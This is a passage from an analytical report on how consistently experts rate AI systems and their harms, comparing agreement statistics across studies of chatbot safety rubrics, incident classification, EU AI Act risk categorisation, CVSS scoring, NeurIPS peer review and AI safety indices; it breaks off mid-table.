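Clinicians can agree much better on closely related material. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested a rubric for how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. AI models played the users in 90 conversations with general-purpose chatbots. Three clinicians from a group of six independently rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot was involved.

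The raters filled in a form with 30 items, each with a short instruction. Their answers determined a rating of "best practice", "suboptimal" or "high potential for harm" in each of five areas, with a separate mark for conversations in which the user showed no sign of risk. Agreement across all areas, measured by alpha, was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82), compared with 0.147 for the three psychiatrists.

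The form settles the question that divided A and C. A chatbot that fails to disclose that it is an AI or remind the user of it can be rated no higher than "suboptimal" for boundaries. A clinician who considers reminders unnecessary can still apply this rule. The disagreement may just have moved to the people who write the rules, but they need to settle it only once, and outsiders can see what they decided.

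The comparison doesn't prove that the form caused the better agreement, because Bentley and colleagues had no group that rated without it. The conversations also varied more in quality, with 31% of ratings at "best practice" and 24% at "high potential for harm", which makes a high alpha easier to reach. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the rubric, and may have shared the company's habits. They trained intensively and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that agreement might be lower among outsiders or with less training.

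The three clinicians were unanimous on 336 of 450 ratings, but their remaining disagreements were often extreme. Among the pairs of ratings that differed, the most common combination was "best practice" and "high potential for harm", at 27.5%. This is partly because the worst item decides the rating for the whole area. If clinicians disagree only about whether a chatbot's crisis advice is specific enough, they can end up disagreeing about whether the chatbot is dangerous.

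### Two experts and three cut-offs

In *MedSkillAudit*, two experts scored add-on skills for medical research agents without a calibration session and reached an ICC of 0.300. This is close to the psychiatrists' overall figure of 0.269, but the similarity doesn't show that calibration makes no difference, because the tasks, experts and scales all differed. The *MedSkillAudit* experts had a rubric with detailed criteria, but they had no practice or worked examples of each verdict, which *MedSkillAudit* recommends adding.

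Each skill's score determined how widely it could be released. Skills that scored below 60 out of 100 were rejected, those from 60 to 74 were suitable only for testing, those from 75 to 84 could have a limited release, and those at 85 or above were ready for general use. The experts' scores differed by an average of 13.8 points, which is wider than the limited-release band.

The two experts disagreed most clearly about failures. All twelve rejected skills had gone to adjudication, the procedure for resolving different verdicts. Based on the published counts, both experts independently rejected at most one of the twelve. For the rest, the verdict depended on how the organisers resolved the disagreement. When the experts were more than one level apart, the organisers used the stricter verdict.

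The lack of anchor examples is only one possible cause. "Expert 1" was two people, the second of whom took over for the last 30 skills. At the same point, "Expert 2" switched from summary workbooks to individual rating files. Judging by their numbering, those 30 skills were for academic writing and miscellaneous tasks. Of these, 28 needed adjudication, compared with 20 of the first 45. The rise may be due to the new rater, the new format or the subject. Among the first 45, which the same experts rated with the same rubric, only one of 15 skills for designing research protocols needed adjudication, compared with ten of 15 for data analysis. The subject therefore seems to matter a good deal.

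### Four audiologists and a clear winner

Audiologists assess and treat hearing problems. Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, compared an AI system with 17 practising audiologists on 58 simulated cases in Chinese and English. Four audiologists, some of them among the 17, served as raters. Each transcript went to two raters, who did not know whether it came from a person or the AI, and nobody scored their own consultation.

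The rubric had 21 items, with a description for every level, and the raters practised on three cases in a one-hour session. The ICC for the overall score was 0.57 for a single rater and 0.73 for the average of two. Yet the AI's average score was higher in all 58 cases. When the same rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI scored higher in 107 of 115 comparisons and tied in three.

| Rater | Cases | Average for the AI | Average for the human audiologists | Difference |
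|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 4.81 | 3.62 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 30 | 4.01 | 3.37 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 26 | 4.77 | 2.43 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 31 | 3.74 | 2.37 | 1.38 |

All four raters prefer the AI, but they would disagree about who passes. If passing required an average score of 4, the AI would pass with three of the four raters. If it required a 3, the human audiologists would pass with only two. Part of this disagreement may be because the raters scored different cases.

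Even the size of the AI's lead depends on the rater. The lead was 1.75 points in Chinese and 0.91 in English, but this gap may overstate the AI's strength in Chinese, because rater 3, who saw by far the largest lead, scored only Chinese cases. Without that rater, the lead in Chinese falls to about 1.3 points, which removes roughly half of the difference between the languages.

An ICC of 0.57 also overstates how well the raters could tell similar consultations apart, because much of the variation in scores comes from the large gap between the AI and the people. If the raters' errors were equally large for both, the published averages and spreads imply a single-rater ICC of about 0.40 for the human consultations alone and close to zero for the AI consultations alone. The same four raters might therefore be of little use for choosing between two good AI systems.

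Agreement on the winner doesn't show that the rubric measures good audiology. Li and colleagues used the rubric's 21 items to develop the AI's instructions, which they acknowledge is circular. One instruction, for example, corresponds directly to an item on checking the patient's understanding. The human audiologists never saw the rubric, so their lower scores may partly reflect that they were conducting ordinary consultations while the AI was following instructions based on the scoring items.

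### A bank's panel without individual scores

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* describes how a panel working for a global bank rated ten agent platforms. The panel watched vendors demonstrate their products and scored them without anchors. The organisers could not calculate agreement between raters because they had only average scores.

The organisers did calculate Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the scores on different dimensions rise and fall together, not how closely raters agree. It was 0.98 for the nine dimensions, so a platform with a high average for memory also tended to have high averages for planning, tool use and nearly everything else. They suspect a *halo effect*, in which a good overall impression raises every score.

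Requiring raters to score against stated evidence might have changed one vendor's result. Portia AI got 2.33 out of 10 for evaluation and explainability, its joint lowest mark, even though its documentation describes tools for that purpose. The organisers think the low mark most plausibly reflects what the vendor chose to demonstrate. They now recommend that raters see evidence for each dimension, such as logs of what an agent did, and that organisers keep every rater's scores.

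The platforms fell into three groups, with totals of 62 to 69, 41 to 43, and 32 to 37 out of 90. When the organisers changed the weights, the order within the groups changed but the groups did not. We can't calculate the margin of error without individual scores, but we can illustrate its possible size. If one rater's general impression is typically off by 1.5 points, and this affects all nine dimensions, that rater's total is off by 13.5 points and the average total of eight raters by almost 5. The difference between two platforms would then have a typical error of nearly 7 points. With an error of that size, the 18.7-point gap between the top two groups would probably be real, but the 2.1-point gap between H2O.ai in first place and Google in second would be almost meaningless.

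### When moderate agreement is enough

Moderate agreement can still produce a reliable ranking if the gaps between systems are large and the same raters score every system, because a harsh rater then lowers every system's score alike. This is why the audiologists agreed on the winner with an ICC of only 0.57. The ranking is much less reliable if different raters score different systems or if the systems' scores are close.

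A pass mark is more demanding because nothing cancels the harshness. If scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark is in the middle, so that half of all cases pass, we can calculate how often two raters would give opposite verdicts:

share of opposite verdicts = arccos(ICC) / 180°

| ICC | Opposite verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 40% |
| 0.57 | 31% |
| 0.73 | 24% |
| 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 14% |

With the audiologists' single-rater ICC, two raters would disagree on whether to pass or fail nearly a third of cases, compared with half if they tossed coins. Two separate panels of two raters would disagree on about a quarter. Even with an ICC of 0.80, which many researchers consider reliable, the verdict on one case in five would depend on who scored it. Opposite verdicts are rarer when most scores are far from the pass mark, so extra raters are most useful for borderline cases.

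The bank's organisers propose removing the most important requirements from the score and making them *gates* that a platform must pass before raters score it. For example, a platform would have to keep a complete record of its actions. High marks elsewhere could not make up for failing a gate.

A yes/no format alone does not make a gate reliable. The audiologists' seven yes/no safety items had single-rater ICCs of only 0.02 to 0.33. The ICCs were low partly because most consultations passed, but the lowest was for whether the consultation recommended "appropriate" investigations, which requires a broad clinical judgement. A gate works better when raters can check a fact. If a hospital decides that its chatbot must always say it is an AI, psychiatrists A and C can both check whether it does, even if A considers the statement unnecessary.

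## Rating the harm and legal risk of AI deployments

Raters can check whether a chatbot says it is an AI, but many questions about deployments concern harm, which may not have happened yet. Suppose the hospital asks its physician and its engineer whether the policy requires staff to report errors, whether the triage chatbot's advice injured the patient who came back by ambulance, and whether its advice could kill someone next year. They can answer the first question by reading the policy. For the second, they need medical records and a view of what the patient would have done without the chatbot. For the third, each has to imagine a patient. If evidence rules work by pointing raters to the same evidence, they should help least with the third question.

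### Harm that might occur

*FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that helps people foresee harms from the AI applications they build. Using applications such as an email summariser and a maths tutor, 42 employees of a large technology company listed 989 possible harms. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, including four who co-wrote the study, then rated the harms, with three raters for each. They marked how far they agreed, on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", that a harm was "likely to occur" and that it would "severely impact" the people concerned. Raters had no description of what counted as likely or severe.

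The average weighted kappa between two raters was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, little better than chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the raters' backgrounds and experiences shaped their ratings, and doubt that more or better raters would solve the problem. They may be right, but the form probably reduced agreement further. A rater who "strongly agrees" that a harm is severe could mean that it is extremely severe, or just be very sure that it is fairly severe. Participants had chosen which harms to write down or report, so the list may have contained few trivial ones, which would also lower kappa.

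Raters may also have pictured different events. For example, the tool suggested that personnel departments might screen job applicants with software that detects toxic language. Some participants imagined the software reading applicants' social media, while another could only imagine it reading cover letters. The likelihood of an unfair rejection depends on which use the rater has in mind. An anchor that defines how bad a "severe" outcome must be doesn't specify which outcome raters should imagine.

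The low agreement also weakens the study's conclusion about the quality of the harms people listed. People who used the tool listed more harms, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the quality stayed the same because average likelihood and severity did not change significantly, but ratings this noisy could easily have hidden a difference.

Physicians agreed much better in a newer study that described the levels of severity for them. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety test for medical AI, three physicians independently rated each possible action in a set of medical cases on a nine-point scale that incorporated the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity. Across 12,747 annotations, the study reports "perfect or near-perfect concordance" for 84%. It counted scores as concordant if they fell within a three-point range. Three people picking numbers at random would meet that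 standard about 19% of the time, and chance agreement would be higher if most actions were clearly good or clearly bad. The physicians therefore seem to have agreed far more often than chance would predict, but the 84% is not directly comparable with a kappa of 0.09.

The described levels may not be the main reason for the difference. The physicians judged a particular action for a particular patient, and medicine has a lot of evidence about what usually follows such actions. The Farsight raters had a short description of a harm to a whole class of people. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies also had described levels, yet Jafari and colleagues report alphas of about zero for both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

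Organisers also have to decide what to do when raters disagree about severity. In *First, do NOHARM*, a recommendation counted as "severe" only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it dropped one level. If each physician independently recognises a truly severe harm 90% of the time, all three will recognise it only 73% of the time, and the final rating will be too low for the other 27% of severe harms. A hospital that used the strictest of the three ratings would instead rate some harms too high.

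An anchor can be harder to apply before an event than after it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians received a definition of "none" which specifies that no symptoms were detected and no treatment was required. A physician can check this in the notes after a patient has followed a chatbot's advice, but has to guess beforehand.

Some anchors for possible harm are also much more precise than others. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the highest of five severity levels means more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence. For unequal treatment, the same level means "systemic oppression at global scale". Experts can at least agree on what a million deaths would be, though the anchor doesn't help them judge whether an AI system will cause them.

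### Harm that has occurred

Databases of AI incidents, which mostly collect news reports, give raters evidence to cite. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) developed a method to find out whether a type of incident is becoming more common in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. To check an AI model that searches the databases, they asked people to classify a sample of entries on injuries from automated vehicles and on harm from chatbots. The raters decided separately whether each entry concerned the right subject and the right event, and could answer "indeterminate". The table gives the average kappa between two human raters.

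| Topic | Right subject | Right event | Both match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles, three raters | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Chatbots, four raters | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

Raters agreed well on what happened but less on whether the user or vehicle involved was one the framework covers. The framework's question about chatbots and self-harm covers only conversations with users in the United States, and its question about vehicles covers only those with higher levels of automation. News reports may omit these details, which probably explains some of the disagreement. For vehicles, raters agreed less on the final decision than on either what happened or whether the vehicle was covered, because a disagreement about either one can change the decision.

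Mengesha and colleagues rightly call this a sanity check, because it had so few raters. The raters also recorded severity and the number of harms, but the published kappas don't cover these, which may well be harder to agree on. When the AI model applied the question about self-harm to one database, it found 12 matching entries for 2025 and estimated that they represented 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Nearly all of those harms came from two entries about large groups of users or chatbots rather than individual cases. Two raters could agree that all 12 entries match and still differ tenfold on the number of harms.

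In a larger study, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed children or could have done so. Two coders used a written codebook to make several kinds of judgement about 150 of the incidents, working independently before they discussed their answers. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure that led to it. Where a report did not confirm that the harm had fully happened, coders could flag a plausible worst case, and kappa for these flags was 0.58.

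Agreement fell as coders moved from judging what happened to judging why it happened and what might have happened. The drop from 0.73 to 0.58 is not conclusive, because each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 and answering yes or no is a different task from choosing among eleven categories. Jiao and colleagues report a single alpha for all harm categories, so we can't tell whether coders agreed more about physical injuries than about psychological harm.

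Coders had most trouble telling apart failures with similar definitions. They confused improper use with malicious use. They also confused non-compliance with rules and violations of contextual norms, such as expectations about what is suitable for children. These last two categories are the main cause of 625 of the 1,331 incidents (47%), and another coder might plausibly have labelled those incidents differently. Jiao and colleagues sensibly treat their findings about causes as provisional.

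Coders can agree on every fact of an incident and still disagree on its main cause. In one example from Jiao and colleagues, an AI system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues classified the main cause as a technical reliability failure and noted that no person had checked the alert before police responded. The codebook allows only one main cause, so a coder who thought the missing check mattered more would have chosen a different one.

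Even the claim that a harm occurred can be hard to document. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a classification that separates tangible harm, such as an observable injury or loss, from intangible harm. Better definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but did not remove them. Annotators often can't tell whether an intangible harm occurred or was only possible. In one incident, YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the election result, but judging whether this harmed anyone is almost as speculative as forecasting.

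Paeth and colleagues also point out that blaming an AI system requires a claim about what would have happened without it. A second classification in the same database handles this uncertainty fairly well by having annotators save the relevant passages from the reports, explain their reasoning and mark each conclusion as known or only potential. This is close to an evidence expectation, and it lets a later reader see whether two annotators disagreed about the evidence or about how much to infer from it.

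### Legal risk

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and attaches more duties to the higher levels, so a wrong classification can lead to penalties. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) examines how 78 employees of a large industrial company classified their own AI systems with an online tool. They answered a fixed series of mostly yes/no or multiple-choice questions, and the tool assigned a risk level based on their answers. It also provided definitions, examples and links to the law. The researchers observed 11 of the employees using the tool, while the other 67 used it alone.

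Each employee classified a different system, so the study can't show how often two people would reach the same result. They would be likely to differ over terms such as "AI system" and "safety component", which the employees struggled with. The AI Act defines "safety component" differently from the EU's rules on machinery, so someone familiar with those rules could apply the wrong definition without noticing.

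Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them had trouble with whether another EU law requires an outside body to assess their product. This question has a factual answer in principle, but finding it may require detailed knowledge of 20 other laws. A rater can therefore lack evidence even when it exists in a public document, so an evidence rule should include directions for finding it.

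When asked whether their system was intended for a prohibited practice, several of the observed employees also considered how somebody might misuse it instead of looking only at its documented purpose, and this often led to the wrong classification. A form that required them to quote the system's stated purpose before answering might have prevented this mistake. Those who worked alone opened the tool's definitions and examples most often, which suggests that they wanted help applying the law more than they wanted its exact text.

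Experts seem to agree more readily when the Act explicitly lists a system's use. All five experts in the study by Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues classified a hiring tool as high risk, and the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. They did not all agree on the other system, whose classification depended on a rule about sorting people by biometric data. Two objected that the documentation alone did not show that the rule applied.

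Judging whether a system complies with the Act is harder than checking whether a document exists. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six people with legal training rated how well excerpts from technical documentation complied, with three raters for each excerpt. Agreement (alpha) was 0.651, despite a training session, and rose to 0.786 when the researchers left out some raters. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from a few raters, but it doesn't show that the others were right.

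*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on different parts of the same law. It split the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements. Four raters then decided whether each requirement mainly called for a document, called for a process or addressed a risk specific to AI. For instance, requiring a provider to state its contact details is a documentation duty, while requiring representative training data addresses an AI-specific risk. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.73 for documentation, 0.66 for processes and 0.61 for AI-specific risks.

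All four raters had the same text and codebook, so missing evidence can't explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to the knowledge needed to recognise risks not named in the law. Agreement varied more widely between individual pairs of raters, with kappas from 0.46 to 0.77 for AI-specific risks.

These figures probably overstate how well the codebook works on new material. The raters had practised on 21 of the 87 requirements, discussing their differences and revising the codebook until kappa reached at least 0.61 for every category. If they agreed completely on those 21 in the final round, kappa for the other 66 would be only about 0.64 for documentation, 0.55 for processes and 0.49 for AI-specific risks, which leaves the categories in the same order. All four raters also worked at the same institution. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that the raters' agreement shows they used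 the codebook consistently, not that their classifications are correct.

### Comparing facts, interpretations and forecasts

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers with backgrounds in AI research had a mainly documentary task: coding what published reports contained about evaluations of AI's social impacts. Working independently, pairs of volunteers coded 390 items and gave the same answer for 85%. The table compares their alphas with the results for interpretations and forecasts.

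| What raters judged | Study | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What a report contains | *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* | Alpha 0.75 and 0.83 |
| Whether a particular event occurred | Mengesha and colleagues | Kappa 0.80 and 0.87 |
| Whether a legal rule calls for a document | Schnitzer and colleagues | Kappa 0.73 |
| Which kind of harm occurred | Jiao and colleagues | Alpha 0.73 |
| Which failure led to the harm | Jiao and colleagues | Alpha 0.67 |
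| Whether documentation complies with the law | *AIReg-Bench* | Alpha 0.65 |
| Whether a legal rule addresses an AI-specific risk | Schnitzer and colleagues | Kappa 0.61 |
| Whether to flag a plausible worst case | Jiao and colleagues | Kappa 0.58 |
| How likely an imagined harm is | Wang and colleagues | Kappa 0.14 |
| How severe an imagined harm is | Wang and colleagues | Kappa 0.09 |

Agreement tends to be higher near the top, where raters can point to a passage in a document. But small gaps between studies mean little because the tasks, scales and raters differ so much, so comparisons within a single study are more informative. Two studies allow such a comparison. In both, agreement was lower when the same raters judged what a text implies than when they judged what it states, by 0.12 for the legal requirements and 0.15 for the incidents.

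The much larger fall, to about 0.1, comes entirely from the Farsight ratings. They were also the only ratings in the table without written definitions of their levels or categories. The lack of definitions, the speculative subject or both could explain the fall.

Raters can also disagree when they work from documents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used public reports to classify how organisations responded to AI incidents. Overall agreement between its two annotators was "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, but their agreement on protections against conflicts of interest was only 0.17. If few responses fell into that subcategory, a handful of mismatches could have produced the low figure.

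The pattern supports the view that experts agree more when they can point to evidence. None of these studies compared the same judgement with and without anchors, so they don't show whether anchors help most when such evidence exists. Anchors could even help forecasts more, because agreement on forecasts has more room to improve. For example, if anchors raised agreement on possible harm from 0.1 to 0.4 and agreement on documented facts from 0.7 to 0.8, the forecasts would gain three times as much and still be less reliable.

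### A test on the same incidents

To find out, researchers could ask raters to score both the harm documented in each incident report and the worst harm that could plausibly have followed, using the same five levels for both. The MIT AI Incident Tracker already has a suitable structure. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes it as covering ten types of harm, with separate severity ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the incident information.

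Half of the raters, chosen at random, would get anchors and evidence rules, and the other half would get general guidance of the same length. The rules would require raters to quote the report for documented harm and, for possible harm, to name a similar incident in which the worse outcome occurred. Researchers could then compare how much the anchors and rules increased agreement for each kind of harm. They should also publish the typical gap in points between two raters' scores, because an agreement coefficient could fall just because most worst cases are severe.

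Such a study would need many incidents. With 150 incidents and two raters in each group, each coefficient would have a margin of error of about 0.1. The comparison involves four coefficients, so its margin would be about 0.2, and halving that would take about 600 incidents. Adding raters would also reduce the margin.

A third group could receive a precise scenario but no anchors, to show how much disagreement comes from raters imagining different events. The question format that Mengesha and colleagues use for past incidents would suit this because it specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. The hospital would ask how many patients with chest pain the triage chatbot will wrongly tell to stay at home this year, rather than whether the chatbot is dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues also give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor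 of 100. A similar rule would stop raters from turning a guess into a score.

Researchers can check forecasts later, unlike many other expert judgements. They could give raters files that predate an incident, mixed with files from similar deployments without one, and see whether the first group gets higher risk ratings. However, a deployment without a reported incident may still have caused harm. Automated vehicles in the United States would be a good place to start, because certain manufacturers and operators there must report specified crashes to the government.

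## Whether scores stay the same when the scoring is repeated

Organisations that rate AI companies or deployments often publish new scores every six or twelve months, and readers tend to treat a rise or fall as news about the company. But a score can change for four different reasons:

- **The deployment changed.** The hospital moved its triage chatbot to a new model, or began reviewing errors every week.
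- **The evidence changed.** The chatbot runs as before, but the hospital has handed over a log that it left out last year.
- **The rubric changed.** A promise of a "prompt" reply used to earn the point, and now the policy must give a number of hours.
- **The raters changed.** A new panel read the file, or the same people judged it differently this time.

Only the part of a score change that comes from the raters counts against their reliability. If the hospital had replaced its chatbot with a much worse one, an unchanged score would be worrying. To measure the raters' part, researchers have to keep the deployment, the evidence and the rubric fixed. They have done this with software flaws and conference papers, but apparently not yet with AI deployments.

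### The same people, nine months later

Security staff rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). They answer eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network, and each question has two to four defined options. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, and fixed cut-offs turn the score into one of five severity levels, from "none" to "critical".

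Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, had 196 CVSS users score security flaws from short written descriptions. Nine months later, 59 of them rescored two of the flaws, mixed with two they had not scored before.

| Flaw | Same severity | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code stored on a web page | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Web server that reveals its software version | 21 | 5 | 6 |
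| Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing safeguard for cookies | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| All | 67 | 24 | 27 |

Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed severity level, and 68% of the participants changed at least one of their two ratings. Ratings moved up about as often as down, so the participants had not become harsher or more lenient as a group. The changes were spread across participants rather than coming from a few careless people. If everyone had the same 43% chance of changing each rating, 68% would change at least one, which matches the observed share.

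The 43% probably overstates how unstable CVSS ratings usually are. Wunder and colleagues picked two of the four flaws because people had scored them less consistently than similar ones in the first survey. The other two are weaknesses that some raters don't think CVSS should cover. Participants also scored alone, but 55% said colleagues always or often review their scores at work.

Because cut-off scores separate the severity levels, changing one answer can change the level. For malicious code stored on a web page, raters must decide whether the attack requires a user to do something. With typical answers to the other questions, "yes" gives a score of 6.1 (medium) and "no" gives 7.2 (high). In the first survey, 58% said yes and 42% said no.

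Under the official guidance, the answer is yes because the victim has to visit the page. But the guidance is in a separate document of examples, and about 30% of the participants had never consulted any of the CVSS documents. Participants who used the documents while scoring gave more correct answers, but years of experience made no difference. A hospital that writes an evidence rule should therefore print it on the scoring form.

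Missing facts may also have made the ratings unstable. Participants in the first survey commented 67 times that they lacked the context to judge a flaw's impact, for example because they didn't know what data the system held. A rater who has to guess what the data is may well guess differently nine months later. Defined options can't prevent that if the file leaves out the facts the rater needs to choose between them.

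The study had no group that rated severity without CVSS, so free judgement might have been more unstable still.

### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analyse the 2014 experiment, which they ran as programme chairs. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the 2021 experiment.

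| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on which both committees decided | 166 | 764 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (26.6%) |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

Beygelzimer and colleagues report 23.0% disagreement for 2021 because they count as agreements another 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews. Without those papers, the two experiments give almost the same result, although the conference grew more than fivefold between them. A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

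Apart from the committee, only the authors' replies differed. Authors answered each committee's reviews separately, and some put more effort into answering the committee that liked their paper. In 50 cases they replied only to the committee that gave the higher average score, but only two of those papers were accepted, so this can't explain much of the disagreement.

The scoring had little structure. Reviewers gave each paper one overall score from 1 to 10, and the labels for these scores mostly described a verdict, such as "Good paper, accept" for a 7 and "Marginally above the acceptance threshold" for a 6 in 2021. Reviewers were asked to comment on originality, quality, clarity and significance, but they decided how much each should count, and no score required particular evidence. The results therefore show how much depends on the panel when experts weigh the criteria themselves, as they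 do for the Future of Life Institute's grades. Cortes and Lawrence suggest scoring each criterion separately and combining the scores by a formula agreed in advance, which neither experiment tested.

Clearer descriptions of the score levels alone would probably not have helped much. Cortes and Lawrence divide the variance of the 2014 scores into 1.28 for differences between papers, 0.24 for reviewers' severity and 1.27 for their different opinions of particular papers. The single-rater ICC for absolute agreement is 1.28/2.79, or 0.46. Removing all differences in severity would raise it only to 0.50. The organisers had already corrected for severity statistically, but the committees still disagreed on a quarter of the papers.

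The 2014 data also suggest that two panels agree less than the agreement within each panel would imply. If one reviewer's reliability is 0.50, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that the averages of two groups of three reviewers will correlate at 0.75. The two committees' averages correlated at only 0.55, with a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.68. Cortes and Lawrence consider 0.55 consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the figure for single reviewers. A likely reason for the shortfall is that members of a committee move closer together when they discuss a paper, but never hear from the other committee. In 2021, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions on 24 papers.

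Some of the disagreement was over decisions that the committee had marked as easy to move up or down. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted those decisions as consistent, disagreement fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. But agreement was especially poor on the best papers. One committee in each pair chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, with only three in common. Repeating a rating may therefore change which items come first more easily than it changes which come in the top half.

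Agreement was no better on a yes/no question. Reviewers could flag a paper for an ethics review, with a link to general guidelines but no rule about what required a flag. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. The committees still matched on about 96% of papers because nearly all papers went unflagged, but kappa was only 0.11.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since 2021. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public reviews from ICLR, another AI conference, to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed there between 2017 and 2025. The estimates range from 20% to 25%, with no clear trend. They are probably somewhat too low, because the same method gave 21.9% when Huang checked it against the 26.6% from NeurIPS. Huang suspects the method counts some of the agreement produced by discussion as real differences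 in quality.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that an experiment of this kind counts anything both panels share, including prejudices, as agreement. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between the scores of accepted papers and their later citation counts. Citations are a poor measure of quality, and accepted papers all have fairly high scores, so this is only weak evidence that the reviewers chose badly.

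### New evidence and new rules

Published ratings of AI companies rarely keep the evidence fixed, and often nobody would want them to. In the 2025 Transparency Index, companies saw their first scores and could reply. On average, their replies changed disclosures on 18.9 indicators and raised scores by 9.71 points out of 100. Before that, the two scorers had disagreed on an average of 10.6 indicators per company. The choice of scorer could therefore have changed the average company's score by at most 10.6 points, and only if the same scorer had been more generous every time. Companies' replies had about as large an effect as that maximum.

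Some of the 9.71 points may come from scorers changing their minds about the same material rather than from new evidence, since a company can convince them that something it had already published meets the standard. The Index's team could tell these cases apart by recording, for every changed score, whether the text in the file had changed.

New disclosures are a real improvement under a transparency rating, which measures disclosure, but under a safety rating they may only give raters a better view of a deployment that is no safer than before.

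Changes between editions are harder to interpret. The Index's average rose by 21 points in 2024 and fell by 17 in 2025. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the unchanged indicators, so new evidence probably explains much of the rise. Wan and colleagues describe the 2025 fall as a deterioration, but most of the indicators and the list of companies had changed by then.

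Comparing only the companies in both editions removes one of these problems, and Meta still lost 29 points and Mistral 37. But Mistral submitted its own report in 2024, while the researchers had to compile one for it in 2025, so both the rubric and the source of the evidence changed. Some of the decline is certainly real, because AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

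A rating organisation can also change the evidence by changing which documents it accepts. For its first ratings, in 2024, SaferAI considered all of a company's public documents. Stelling and colleagues now consider only the safety policy, partly because a research paper may describe something the company did once and then dropped. They mention a 2022 paper in which Anthropic described open-ended testing for unknown risks. Under the new rule, a company gets no credit for such a paper unless its policy also commits it to the practice. A company could therefore lose points between editions without changing anything it does or publishes.

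The narrower scope is defensible. Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their method fixed so that readers can follow companies over time, and they re-scored the affected criteria when a company revised its policy during the assessment. If they published the scores from before and after each revision, readers could see fairly clearly what the revision changed, because the criteria and the raters would be the same.

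### A letter grade that turned on 0.02 points

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave OpenAI a C+ overall. The July 2026 edition gave it a C, with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.30 needed for a C+. The text of the July report lists the grade as a C+, but the C in its summary table fits the institute's other grades, which it rounds down. For instance, Anthropic received a C+ for a score of 2.66, although that is much closer to the 2.7 needed for a B-.

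If all seven experts had graded all six domains, OpenAI's overall score would be the average of 42 grades. To keep its C+, OpenAI would have needed 0.02 × 42, or 0.84, more grade points in total. One step on the scale, such as from a B- to a B, is worth 0.3 or 0.4, so it would have been enough for three experts to each grade one domain one step higher. Fewer might have been enough, because not every expert grades every domain.

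A difference of 0.02 is well within the margin of error. Suppose the experts' grades for one company in one domain typically vary by only 0.3 points, and all 42 errors are independent. The overall score would still have a typical error of 0.3/√42, or about 0.05. If the grades vary by a full letter, the error would be about 0.15.

The panel grading the companies also changed, from eight experts in December to seven in July, because two left and one joined. If the two who left had graded OpenAI 0.1 points higher than the other six, and the new expert matched those six, the change of panel alone would have lowered OpenAI's score by 0.025. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether anything like this happened.

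The Future of Life Institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, both in the domain of current harms. They are an unlikely cause of OpenAI's lower grade, because its grade in that domain went up:

| Domain | OpenAI, December 2025 | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ | B | C+ |
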